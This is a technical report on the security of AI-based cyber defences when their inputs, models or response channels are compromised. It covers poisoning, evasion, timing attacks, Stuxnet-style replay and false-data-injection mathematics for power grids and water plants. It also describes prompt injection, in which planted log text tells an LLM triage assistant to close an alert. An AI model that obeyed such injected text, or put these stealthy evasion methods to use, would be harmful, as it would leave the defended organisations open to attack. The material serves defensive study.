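# Security of AI-Based Defences When the AI or Its Inputs Are Compromised

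## What an AI-based defence is made of and what it trusts

An AI-based defence uses a learned model to decide what counts as an attack or how to respond to one. Some of these models are small and classify files on a laptop. Others are large language models (LLMs) that read security alerts and write a verdict. Older defences rely mostly on signatures, which are rules people write to match known malicious activity. A learned model instead gets its patterns from large amounts of past data. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) explains the hope that such a model will recognise malicious code no one has catalogued yet or detect unusual network behaviour.

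The model works on records that other software creates and transmits, not on the attack itself, and more software acts on its verdict. An attacker who cannot fool the model may still compromise any of this software. The model then correctly processes false records, or produces a correct verdict that is never carried out.

### Four systems

A network intrusion detector examines traffic between machines and flags connections that look like a break-in. Corelight, a company that sells one, added machine-learning models for encrypted traffic in March 2026, along with an AI agent that investigates the riskiest machines and accounts every day, according to Help Net Security's *Corelight’s Agentic Triage turns SOC alerts into evidence-backed investigations* (2026). The same product can quarantine a computer or block traffic at the firewall. (That it makes the work "up to 10x faster" is the vendor's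 claim.)

A malware classifier runs on an employee's computer and scores files as harmless or malicious. Hoffman described machine learning as already common in malware detection in 2021, usually closely supervised and used alongside other techniques. It is still usually used this way.

Water plants have a different sort of detector. It is part of an industrial control system (ICS), the sensors, controllers and actuators that run a physical process. The detector uses the state of the pumps and valves to predict a tank level or flow rate, and raises an alarm when the residual, the gap between the reported and predicted values, grows too large. Researchers have tried many such detectors on test plants and recorded data, but it is much less clear how far working utilities rely on them in 2026.

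The newest of the four is an LLM that triages alerts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. Triage means deciding which alerts to close and which to pass to a person. Automation is attractive because a large SOC can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of automated screening published since 2015. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026; 444 respondents), 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

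Products differ considerably in how much they are allowed to do on their own. *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams* (Daws, 2026) describes a technical preview that investigates alerts and proposes responses, with evidence attached. Blackpoint Cyber's agent contains "high-confidence" threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

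### One event, from occurrence to response

*The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard) lists the work of any SOC as collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging alerts, investigating some of them and responding. *Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Requirements* (Wood and Erlinger, 2007), written for the body that sets Internet standards, gives a finer breakdown, with a sensor that collects data, an analyser that looks for trouble in it, and a manager that receives the analyser's alerts and notifies a human operator. Here, "detector" means the analyser, the part that turns observations into an alarm, a score or a verdict.

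Suppose an outsider requests hundreds of guessed page addresses from a company's web server, hoping that one leads somewhere private. The server answers most of these requests with an error, and logs the time, the sender's address and the requested page for every one. The server is the sensor here, and every later step of the defence depends on its software being sound, its logging being on, and its log matching what happened.

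A forwarding program then sends the lines to a central store. They are now telemetry, which means the logs, network records and measurements that a defence receives from the system it protects. The store's operators assume that each line came from the server it names and that nothing was lost, altered or repeated on the way. Wood and Erlinger wrote their requirements for a later link, from analyser to manager, but the same needs apply here. They require reliable delivery, proof of identity in both directions, a separate key for each sender and protection against changes to the content. They also ask for resistance to flooding, because an intruder who swamps the link can stop every message without forging any.

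All of this protects a message as it travels between two programs, but doesn't show whether the message was true when it was sent. An intruder who controls the web server can make it sign and deliver false log lines, which will pass all of these checks.

Next, software splits each line into fields and puts the events in order, which assumes a known format and clocks that roughly agree. Wood and Erlinger require that a manager be able to reconcile times from different time zones, but they set no accuracy requirement for the clocks because, they argue, a message format cannot guarantee it. A server whose clock is an hour out can make one burst of activity look like two unrelated ones.

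The detector turns the ordered fields into a score $s$, say between 0 and 1. The score is meaningful only if the fields still mean what they meant in the training data and the running model is the one its developers tested. Assurance is weaker here than on the transport link, where cryptography provides much of it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack information-theoretic security proofs. Engineers adopt many of the known protections because they appear to work.

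If $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the system sends an alert. Wood and Erlinger want the alert format to support a degree of confidence, because an organisation may deliberately set $\tau$ low to catch anything unusual. A person or an LLM then looks for more evidence and decides. But that search usually runs on the same central store that produced the alert, so the investigator can't see log lines missing from the store either, and the second check is less independent than it seems.

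The last step is the response, perhaps an order to the firewall to block the sender's address. It assumes that the verdict is right, that the address really belongs to the attacker, and that the firewall receives the order and obeys it. The response channel is the set of commands and privileges by which a defence acts. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of LLM agents that run networks and cloud services, write each level of autonomy $k$ as

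$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\; T_k^{\text{write}},\; G_k)$$

where $T_k^{\text{read}}$ is the set of tools that only look things up, $T_k^{\text{write}}$ the set that can change something, and $G_k$ the checks that the agent cannot bypass, such as a human approval. An assistant that only summarises alerts has an empty $T_k^{\text{write}}$. Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much thinner evidence for agents that make changes.

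### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a defence flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal events that it flags. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded company logs that included a staged attack. They had the model GPT-4.1 triage 1,247 alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 benign, by five methods. One method, in which the model wrote and answered questions to check its own verdict, passed 67 of the attack alerts to an analyst, a detection rate of 29.8%. Another, in which the model criticised and revised its verdict, passed on 65 of the benign alerts, a false-alarm rate of 6.4%.

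Neither rate gives the share of alerts that turn out to be false, which is what analysts actually feel. That share also depends on how rare attacks are. If a fraction $p$ of events are attacks, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are false} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + d\,p}$$

Take a million events a day with 100 attacks among them, and a detector with $d = 99\%$ and $f = 1\%$. It flags 99 attacks and 9,999 normal events, so about 99% of its alerts are false even though it is wrong about only one normal event in a hundred. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for triage by several cooperating LLM agents, cites "false-positive rates" near 99% in SOCs, and the figure almost certainly means this share of alerts. (The industry surveys it also cites put the share at 40–45%, so the number varies a lot with who is counting.)

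A detection rate also measures performance on a particular set of attacks. Hoffman gives the example of a classifier that detects 99 percent of malware but fails completely against a clever deception.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker can compromise an AI-based defence in three ways: by controlling its inputs, its model or surrounding software, or its response channel.

An attacker who controls the inputs can mount several kinds of attack. A falsified input is an observation that someone has altered, delayed, replayed or withheld, so that it no longer reflects what happened, as when the Stuxnet worm replayed normal readings to the operators of an Iranian enrichment plant. In evasion, the record is accurate, but the attacker chooses a file, message or action that a working detector will misclassify, for instance by reworking a malicious program until the classifier scores it as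 ordinary. Prompt injection is text in an LLM's input data that the model treats as an instruction, such as a sentence in a log entry telling the triage assistant to close the alert. It is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted data as one stream of text.

An attacker who controls the model or its software does not need to disguise each attack. Poisoning means corrupting the data a detector learns from, either in its initial training or later. For example, an attacker can add malware labelled "harmless" to a training collection so that the finished classifier lets that family of malware through. A tampered update or an altered code library can have the same effect. An attacker who controls the response channel can defeat even a detector that is always right, by cancelling its commands or issuing new ones that appear to come from it.

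Vassilev and colleagues also sort attackers by what they control. For predictive models, their list includes the data a model receives in use, its training data, its parameters and its source code, which fit under the first two kinds of compromise. They leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity, so the list omits control of the commands a defence can issue. That scope is too narrow for a defence with write access. Bilal and colleagues do include privilege boundaries and excessive agency among their threats.

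| System | Attacker controls the inputs | Attacker controls the model or its software | Attacker controls the response channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion detector | A sensor omits the intruder's connections from its records | A tampered update ignores one range of addresses | The intruder has the firewall block the company's own customers |
| Malware classifier | A malicious program resembles a harmless one closely enough to pass | Mislabelled training files make one malware family look safe | The intruder quarantines a file that the computer needs |
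| Water-plant detector | A sensor reports a steady level while the tank drains | The learned picture of "normal" includes the attacker's readings | The intruder shuts a valve that should stay open |
| LLM triage assistant | A log entry contains text addressed to the assistant | Someone rewrites the assistant's standing instructions | The intruder uses the assistant's privileges to lock staff out |

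This report classifies compromises by what the attacker controls, regardless of the damage. If planted log text leads a triage assistant to lock an innocent user's account, the compromise is of an input, because the attacker never controlled the response channel. One kind of compromise can also lead to another over time. When a detector retrains on its own telemetry, any readings an attacker falsified earlier become poisoned training data.

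### Failures without a compromise

AI-based defences can miss many attacks even without tampering. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, the logs, model and tools were all intact, yet each of the five methods dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Much of the problem was how the model handled empty search results. With a method that searches step by step, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, against 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing, but the model tended to treat it as a reason to close the case. This suggests that an attacker might gain a lot by deleting records, though the experiment did not test that.

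Tsegai and colleagues then built a system around the same model in which a separate agent challenges each proposed verdict. The system closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has completed a sufficiently thorough search. Missed attacks fell to 3.1%, while the share of alerts sent to analysts rose from between 8.5% and 14.0% to 18.4%. The improvement is large, but they measured it on the same alerts that had exposed the failures behind the design, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning.

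GPT-5 did better from the start in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), recognising false alarms almost perfectly on sets of 100 and 35 alerts. It was a newer model than the one Tsegai and colleagues tested. Its task was also easier, because each alert came with a selected traffic capture, whereas their model had to work out where to look.

An attack can also go unseen because no sensor covers it, as when an intruder moves between two machines whose traffic no sensor copies. This differs from a withheld input, where the attacker stops a record that would otherwise have arrived. After an incident, investigators can distinguish the possible causes by asking what single repair would have produced the right outcome. If an accurate record would have been enough, someone falsified the input or a sensor broke. If another sensor was needed, the attack went through a blind spot. If the records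 were accurate and the software was untouched, the cause was either evasion or ordinary error, which differ only in the attacker's intent.

### Trust anchors and lost safeguards

A defence cannot check every component it relies on. A trust anchor is a component that the rest of the defence has to assume is sound. A malware classifier, for example, usually relies on the operating system to give it the true contents of a file, and has no other way to read the disk. An intruder who controls the operating system therefore also controls the classifier's inputs, however good the classifier is.

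Designers also have to decide what happens when a safeguard stops working altogether. A fail-open system lets activity continue, so if a mail scanner crashes, messages go through unscanned. A fail-closed system stops the activity, so it holds all mail until the scanner is back. An attacker who can crash the scanner can therefore get messages past it in the first case and halt mail delivery in the second. For a mail server, either outcome may be a day's annoyance. The consequences are more serious at a water plant whose anomaly detector goes down, whether the plant stops pumping or keeps pumping with no detector while someone tampers with it.

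## The gap between what sensors report and what happened

A malware classifier that reads the disk through a compromised operating system is one example of a limit that applies to every detector. The argument for it is short:

1. A detector's verdict depends only on the observations it receives.
2. An attacker may be able to make the observations during an attack resemble those of normal operation.
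3. To the extent that the attacker succeeds, no detector can tell the two apart, however capable it is.

Suppose every possible set of readings is as likely during an attack as during normal operation. A detector that flags 1% of normal hours will then flag 1% of attack hours too. A larger model or more training data won't help, because the readings contain no information about whether an attack is happening. Real attacks usually resemble normal operation less closely, and a standard result in statistics gives the best performance a detector can achieve for any degree of resemblance.

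### How resemblance limits detection

Let $P$ be the probability distribution of observations in normal operation and $Q$ the distribution during an attack. An observation here means everything the detector receives before it decides, which could be one reading or a week of logs. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of observations $A$:

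$$TV(P,Q) = \max_A |Q(A) - P(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x) - P(x)|$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical, and 1 when no observation can occur under both.

Any detector amounts to a choice of a set $R$ of observations that raise an alarm. Its detection rate is $d = Q(R)$ and its false-alarm rate is $f = P(R)$. Since $R$ is one of the sets $A$ in the definition,

$$d - f = Q(R) - P(R) \le TV(P,Q)$$

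A detector that decides partly by chance is an average of detectors like this, so the same limit holds for it.

At a distance of 0.05, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can therefore catch at most 6% of attacks. It would reach 6% if, for example, it alerted on a warning code that appeared in 1% of normal hours and 6% of attack hours, and every other observation was at least as common in normal hours as in attack hours. In the earlier example of a million events, this detector would catch 6 of the 100 attacks instead of 99, with the same number of false alarms.

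Many detectors fall well short of the limit. For example, a tank gauge might report low, middle or high with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10% in normal operation, and 10%, 75% and 15% during an attack. The distance is again 0.05. Flagging every high reading catches 15% of attacks but has a false-alarm rate of 10%. To lower that rate to 1%, the detector would have to flag only one high reading in ten, and it would then catch just 1.5% of attacks.

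Radio engineers use the same mathematics to hide a transmission from a listener. According to *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020), the distance equals one minus the sum of the false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities of the listener's best test. This equals $d - f$, so the best possible detector reaches the bound at some false-alarm rate. But its designer would need to know both $P$ and $Q$, while real defenders have to estimate normal behaviour from past data and have few examples of attacks.

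Time usually favours the defender, because small differences add up. Total variation distance is awkward to calculate for long series of observations, as *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) notes, so researchers often work with relative entropy instead. This is another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and for independent readings it simply adds up from one reading to the next. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) uses it to define an attack that stays hidden however long it lasts. If $D_t$ is the relative entropy between attacked and normal observations up to time $t$, the attack must satisfy

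$$D_t \le \ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{for every } t$$

*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) bounds total variation by $TV \le \sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$. Together the two inequalities give $TV \le \varepsilon$ at all times, so the detection rate never exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than $\varepsilon$.

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the attacker must keep $D_t$ below about 0.0025. If each independent reading adds 0.0001, the attack reaches that limit after 25 readings. After 10,000 readings $D_t$ is 1, and the formula guarantees only that the distance is below 0.80, which is too weak to ensure that the attack stays hidden. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) uses a looser definition of stealth that limits the average relative entropy per step, so the total can grow indefinitely and a patient defender may eventually detect the attack.

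### Where the premises can fail

A verdict depends only on observations, if "observations" includes everything that reaches the defence. A distance calculated for network traffic leaves out the camera in the pump room and the technician who notices that a pipe is hot. Adding a channel can never reduce the distance, and one uncompromised channel can sometimes raise it from near 0 to near 1. Processing the data, such as turning detailed logs into hourly counts, can shrink the distance or leave it unchanged, but never increase it. So a defender whose detector is already close to its limit needs another source of data more than a better model.

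The premise about the attacker is much easier to challenge, since few attackers control every input. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) cites two seemingly conflicting experiments on industrial detectors. Erba and colleagues found that replaying old readings worked poorly when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the monitored values, but Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on a water-treatment system by compromising an average of 2.87 out of 12 monitored sensors.

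The results probably differ because replayed values from some sensors clash with live values from the rest, whereas Zizzo and colleagues tailored their false values to one detector. Fooling one detector doesn't establish that $P$ and $Q$ are close, because another detector might have caught the attack from the same readings. An attacker may also do better than replay by calculating false readings that fit a model of the plant.

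An operator can also expose sensor readings recorded earlier and replayed by an attacker by making a small, unpredictable change to a pump and checking whether the readings respond. The bound still holds for the new observations, but the attacker now has to imitate a response they couldn't have recorded.

### One stream of packets, two readings

An attacker can sometimes make the record differ from what happened without touching a sensor. A network monitor usually receives a copy of the traffic and has to work out what the target machine will do with it. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that an accurate copy isn't enough to predict this, because the monitor and the target can interpret the same packets differently.

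If the monitor accepts a packet that the target rejects, the target may receive "ATTACK" while the monitor reconstructs "ATXTACK". If the monitor rejects a packet that the target accepts, the monitor may end up with "ATTCK". A search for "ATTACK" fails in both cases. Making the monitor stricter makes the extra letter less likely but the missing letter more likely.

Some of these differences are bugs, but others are ambiguities that no monitor can resolve from the packets alone. A packet may expire after it passes the monitor but before it reaches the target, or the target may run out of memory and drop it. Two fragments with different contents may also have the same position in a message, and operating systems differ in which one they keep. To resolve such cases, the monitor needs a second source of information, such as a map of the network or a list of the operating systems on it.

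Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial products by sending a known web-server attack in differently arranged packets, with a real target machine as the control. All four detected the attack when it arrived in the ordinary way. None detected it in any of the fragmentation tests they were given, because none could reassemble the fragments, although the target could. Vendors could fix this shortcoming of the 1998 products.

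Ambiguities in how overlapping data is reassembled persist. Two widely used monitors, Suricata and Snort, now let users assign each protected machine the reassembly rules of its operating system. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) tested those rules, and the single set of rules in a third monitor, Zeek, against four families of operating system. Two pieces of data can overlap in nine ways, so the four families give 36 combinations for each network protocol. The table shows how many of the 36 each monitor reassembled differently from the machine it was protecting.

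| Protocol | Suricata | Snort | Zeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | 8 (22%) | 4 (11%) | 9 (25%) |
| IPv6 | 9 (25%) | 6 (17%) | 28 (78%) |
| TCP | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 11 (31%) |

Part of the problem is that Suricata and Snort took their rules from research published in 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they handle overlapping IPv4 data. The results also assume that someone has matched every machine to the correct rules, which is difficult in an organisation with hundreds of machines and changing addresses. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) found that Suricata and Snort matched current operating systems on every overlap of two TCP segments, but differed on some overlaps of three, except that Snort still matched Windows.

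These percentages describe test cases, not ordinary traffic, where the most common overlap is a harmless retransmission of the same data. Conflicting overlaps should therefore be rare enough to look suspicious in the raw packets, even when the reconstructed text looks harmless, and Zeek users can turn on alerts for overlaps. If the reassembly software silently keeps one version and discards the other, a learned detector that works from the reconstructed text never receives the best evidence.

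### Stuxnet's 21 seconds

The Stuxnet malware went further and falsified the readings. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) uses the malware's code and photographs of the Natanz enrichment plant to reconstruct two attacks on the plant's centrifuges. Only one attack replayed recorded readings, although many accounts attribute the replay to the other.

The replay was part of an attack on the system that protected groups of centrifuges from excess pressure. The malicious code ran on the industrial controllers, between the sensors and the plant's own control program. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and then played them back in a loop while it closed valves and let the gas pressure rise. Operators' screens, software alarm routines and the control program all received the old values. The control program kept running, but its commands no longer had any effect. Langner thinks, with some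 uncertainty, that the malware also miscalibrated the pressure sensors so that separate pressure controllers would treat any pressure as normal.

A better alarm routine would not have helped if it checked each reading on its own, because the values were genuine but out of date. A detector that examined several minutes of readings might in principle have detected the loop, since real pressure measurements fluctuate and almost never repeat exactly every 21 seconds. An attacker who expected this could make a longer recording or add noise.

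The other attack changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. It suspended the control program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that displayed them would have shown the last normal figure, which would have looked right because rotor speed is normally constant. In one run, the malware raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes. In another, about a month later, it took fifty minutes to slow the rotors to 120 revolutions per minute and bring them back up. The malware could not hide the sound of 164 centrifuges slowing down, and Langner argues that experienced staff could have heard it if they had taken off their ear protection.

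It is unclear how well the deception worked. Langner says that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The code is good evidence of what the attackers intended, but much weaker evidence of how long the deception worked.

### Changing only the timing

Stuxnet's replay required control of the plant's controllers. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi study a far weaker attacker, who controls only when their own packets are sent. Many network detectors sort packets into time windows and calculate statistics for each window. Sending a packet a fraction of a second earlier or later can put it in a neighbouring window and change the statistics of both windows. Ennaji and colleagues call the resulting false picture a "phantom state". The attacker doesn't change the packets' contents or order,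 and never has to query the detector.

Their study, a preprint from October 2026, uses recorded traffic from two industrial datasets, ToN-IoT and CIC IIoT 2025, with seven types of attack from each. They divided the traffic into two-second windows and calculated five features for each: the number of packets, the total bytes, the duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. They trained three classifiers on unaltered traffic: random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and a simple neural network. They then shifted the timestamps of attack packets. Each shift was limited to the usual variation in the gaps on that packet's connection, and to a cap of between 0.1 and 1 second. They repeated each test with five random seeds.

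The table gives some average success rates at the one-second cap. Success means that a classifier flagged an attack window before the shift but not after it.

| Attack and dataset | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed denial of service, CIC IIoT 2025 | 87% | 85% | 96% |
| Denial of service, CIC IIoT 2025 | 79% | 81% | 91% |
| Backdoor, ToN-IoT | 22% | 17% | 23% |
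| Ransomware, ToN-IoT | 6% | 6% | 41% |
| Distributed denial of service, ToN-IoT | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The effect depends on the traffic. The denial-of-service attacks in the CIC data tie up a server with slow, sparse connections, which spread a few packets over many windows. Shifting packets can greatly change these windows or even empty them. An emptied window produces no record, and Ennaji and colleagues count it as a success for the attacker. They say they also calculated success for surviving windows only, but their main results table has a single rate for each classifier. Some of the 96% may therefore reflect missing windows rather than misclassified ones.

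Larger shifts were also easier to catch. On the backdoor traffic, a detector that compared expected and actual packet times missed 92% of the altered traffic at the 0.1-second cap and 34% at the one-second cap. A monitor of the gaps between packets missed over 91% throughout, but its designers had set it to tolerate the same variation that the attack stayed within.

An attack that changed the features directly and repeatedly queried the random forest succeeded more often on the backdoor traffic. But it needed 29,120 queries, which a defender who logs queries would have a good chance of noticing.

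The paper announces tests of an attacker who can only delay packets and of one who guesses the window length wrongly, but gives no results for either. The second test matters a lot because an outsider wouldn't normally know where the windows begin and end. The researchers also edited timestamps in recordings, so they didn't test whether the attacks would still do damage if someone sent the packets at the new times.

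Strictly, this is evasion rather than a falsified input, because the packets would actually arrive at the logged times. A compromised device that held back another machine's readings would be falsifying them. Ennaji and colleagues leave attacks on the relative timing of several sensors to future work.

An earlier timing attack, TANTRA, is closer to the original argument because it makes attack traffic resemble harmless traffic. As Ennaji and colleagues describe it, TANTRA learns the gaps between harmless packets on the target network and sends attack packets with similar gaps. It evaded three detectors 99.99% of the time on average, but the attacker first had to capture harmless traffic from the network. The TANTRA paper proposes retraining detectors on the reshaped traffic. Ennaji and colleagues doubt that retraining alone would stop the phantom-state attack, because the problem arises when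 software sorts packets into windows, before the classifier runs. Keeping the raw arrival times as well as the window statistics would at least preserve the evidence for another detector.

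## False measurements that fit the model of the plant

Replayed readings often conflict with live readings from sensors that the attacker doesn't control. An attacker who understands how a plant's readings depend on one another can avoid this by calculating false values that agree with each other and with the unaltered readings. Researchers first worked out the mathematics for power grids, where engineers know the equations that link the readings and use them to catch faulty meters.

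### Estimating the state of a grid

Grid operators can't measure everything they need to know, and their meters make errors. A control centre therefore estimates the state of the grid from all the readings together. In the simplest model, the state is a list $x$ of $n$ voltage angles, one for each bus (a junction where lines, generators or customers connect). The power on a line depends on the difference between the angles at its two ends. Engineers call this the DC model, although it is a linear approximation of an alternating-current (AC) grid. It relates $m$ meter readings $z$ to the state by

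$$z = Hx + e$$

where $e$ is the meter error. The matrix $H$ depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are normally more meters than state variables, so the control centre looks for the state that fits all the readings best, using weighted least squares:

$$\hat{x} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz$$

Here $W$ is a diagonal matrix that gives accurate meters more weight than inaccurate ones.

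The estimate implies readings $H\hat{x}$ that never quite match the real ones. The difference $z - H\hat{x}$ is the residual, and the control centre raises an alarm if its length $\|z - H\hat{x}\|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the meter errors follow a normal distribution and engineers scale each difference by its meter's typical error, the squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with $m - n$ degrees of freedom. Engineers can then choose $\tau$ to give an acceptable false-alarm rate.

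Suppose a small grid has two state variables and three equally accurate meters, which read $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. If the true state is (5, 3) and the meters make no errors, the readings are (5, 3, 2) and the residual is zero. If an attacker raises the first reading to 6, no state can produce the resulting readings (6, 3, 2), because 6 minus 3 is not 2. The least-squares estimate is about (5.67, 3.33), which implies readings of (5.67, 3.33, 2.33). Each differs by 1/3 from the reading the control centre received, so the residual is $\sqrt{3 \times (1/3)^2} \approx 0.58$.

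If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of about 0.2 gives a 5% false-alarm rate, and this attack sets off the alarm. But the alarm does not show which meter is wrong, because all three are off by the same amount.

### An attack that leaves the residual unchanged

If the attacker also raises the third reading from 2 to 3, the readings become (6, 3, 3), which fit the state (6, 3) perfectly. The residual is zero again, and the control centre's estimate of $x_1$ is wrong by 1.

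Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this works for any grid under the DC model. The attacker picks an error $c$ to introduce into the estimate and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TW(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

because $(H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWH$ is the identity matrix. The new residual is

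$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is the old residual. In the example, $c = (1, 0)$ and $Hc = (1, 0, 1)$.

The residual doesn't depend on the size of $c$, so the attacker can make the error as large as they like, and lowering $\tau$ doesn't help. Each meter's residual is also unchanged, so methods that look for a faulty meter in the pattern of residuals can't detect the attack, and neither can a neural network that receives only the residuals.

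The attacker must control the right meters. In the example, any two of the three are enough, but one is not. In general, an attacker who controls more than $m - n$ meters can always find a suitable $a$, whichever meters they are.

An attacker who controls too few meters for an exact attack can still exploit the tolerance for ordinary errors. With a threshold of 0.2, someone who controls only the first meter can raise its reading by about 0.34 without an alarm, which moves the estimate of $x_1$ by about 0.23. Real meter noise would use up some of this tolerance. In their extended paper of the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) call this a generalised attack and prove that, when no exact attack is possible, the threshold limits the error a generalised attack can cause.

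### Four meters out of 1,122

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five IEEE test systems, standard model grids with 9 to 300 buses. When the attacker could choose which meters to compromise and only needed to cause some error in the estimate, four meters were enough in every system, including the largest, which had 1,122.

The number is so small because most entries of $H$ are zero. The meters in these tests recorded the power entering each bus and the flow at both ends of each line. The angle at a bus with only one line therefore affects just four readings: the power entering that bus, the power entering its neighbour, and the flow at each end of the line between them. An attacker who changes those four readings by mutually consistent amounts shifts only the estimated angle at that bus.

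Attackers with more specific aims needed to control more meters. On the 300-bus system, an attacker needed about 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen variable, and between 55 and 140 to do the same for ten variables without disturbing the rest. Attackers who couldn't choose their meters were much less likely to be able to attack. With a random 30% of the meters, an attack of any kind was possible in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus system and only about 10% on the 118-bus system.

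Liu and colleagues concede several practical limits. The attacker has to know $H$, which changes whenever a line fails or goes out for maintenance. Normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations. The linear model becomes inaccurate in large grids, so an attack calculated from it may have less effect there. The tests also measured errors in the estimate rather than damage to a grid. Any damage would depend on how operators used the estimate, and experienced operators might notice something wrong.

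The 2009 paper warned that the attack might lead to blackouts over large areas, but the 2011 version concluded that such attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

### Attackers who don't have the equations

Later research has weakened the case that secrecy about $H$ protects a grid. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) used the full AC model, $z = h(x) + e$, in which $h$ is nonlinear. As the state varies, $h(x)$ traces out a curved surface in the space of all possible readings. The residual measures how far the actual readings are from that surface. An attack that moves the readings along the surface leaves the residual small, just as adding $Hc$ does in the linear model.

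The simulated attacker had past readings and knew the general form of the power-flow equations, which is the same for every AC grid, but did not know the properties of the lines. The attacker used the readings and equations to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. Changing the compressed numbers before reconstruction produces false readings.

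An ordinary autoencoder trains only on normal data, so it may produce readings far from the surface. Xiao and Weng therefore built the known trigonometric terms of the power-flow equations into the reconstruction. When they removed those terms in a test on a 57-bus grid, the residuals grew and the standard alarm caught the false readings more easily.

Xiao and Weng tested six grids of 14 to 200 buses, using real demand data from Pittsburgh and 2% meter noise. They ran the attacks against two detectors, the chi-squared test and a learned detector that flags readings its autoencoder reconstructs badly. At every false-alarm setting from 0.1% to 10%, both detectors passed the attacked readings at least as often as they were set to pass normal ones, so they did no better than an alarm going off at random at the same rate. The learned detector missed more of the attacks than the chi-squared test,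 which they attribute to its reliance on past data instead of the grid's equations.

The experiments are more convincing than the theorem, which assumes that the autoencoder reproduces every normal reading exactly, including the noise. A network that compresses its input can't do that with noisy data. The attacker could also rewrite any reading in the grid, which is far more power than controlling four meters.

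An attacker's access matters as much as its knowledge. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) studies an attacker who knows neither the grid nor the detector and can write to only some of the sensors. It warns that ignoring this limit on access can overstate what an attack can achieve, because the false values must also agree with the readings the attacker can't change. It also argues that evasion rates alone are a poor measure of an attack's strength. This is surely right, because a change too small to affect any decision would evade almost every detector.

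Defenders may do better by adding the grid's equations back into a learned detector. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) points out that if attacker and detector both learn from the same measurements, the false readings will resemble the normal variation that the detector has learned to accept. The detector it proposes also uses the layout of the grid, including the closed loops that its lines form. The differences in voltage angle around any such loop must add up to zero, and an attacker who works only from statistics may get this slightly wrong. This check does not catch an attacker who has the correct $H$, because readings shifted by $Hc$ obey every rule that follows from $H$.

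None of these results comes from a working grid, and some of the simulated grids are small. For example, *GenAI-FDIA* (2026) uses generative models to produce false readings and tests them on grids of 14 and 30 buses.

### Learned models of water plants

Detectors for water plants more often learn from past readings how levels, flows, pumps and valves change together. Two early studies, from 2019 and 2020, tested the neural networks of that time.

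Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) used two datasets in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. BATADAL comes from a simulated water network and has 43 readings, while WADI comes from a real test plant in Singapore and has 82 readings. Their main detector was an autoencoder trained on normal operation, which raised an alarm when it reconstructed the readings badly. It flagged 60% of the time steps under attack in BATADAL and 68% in WADI.

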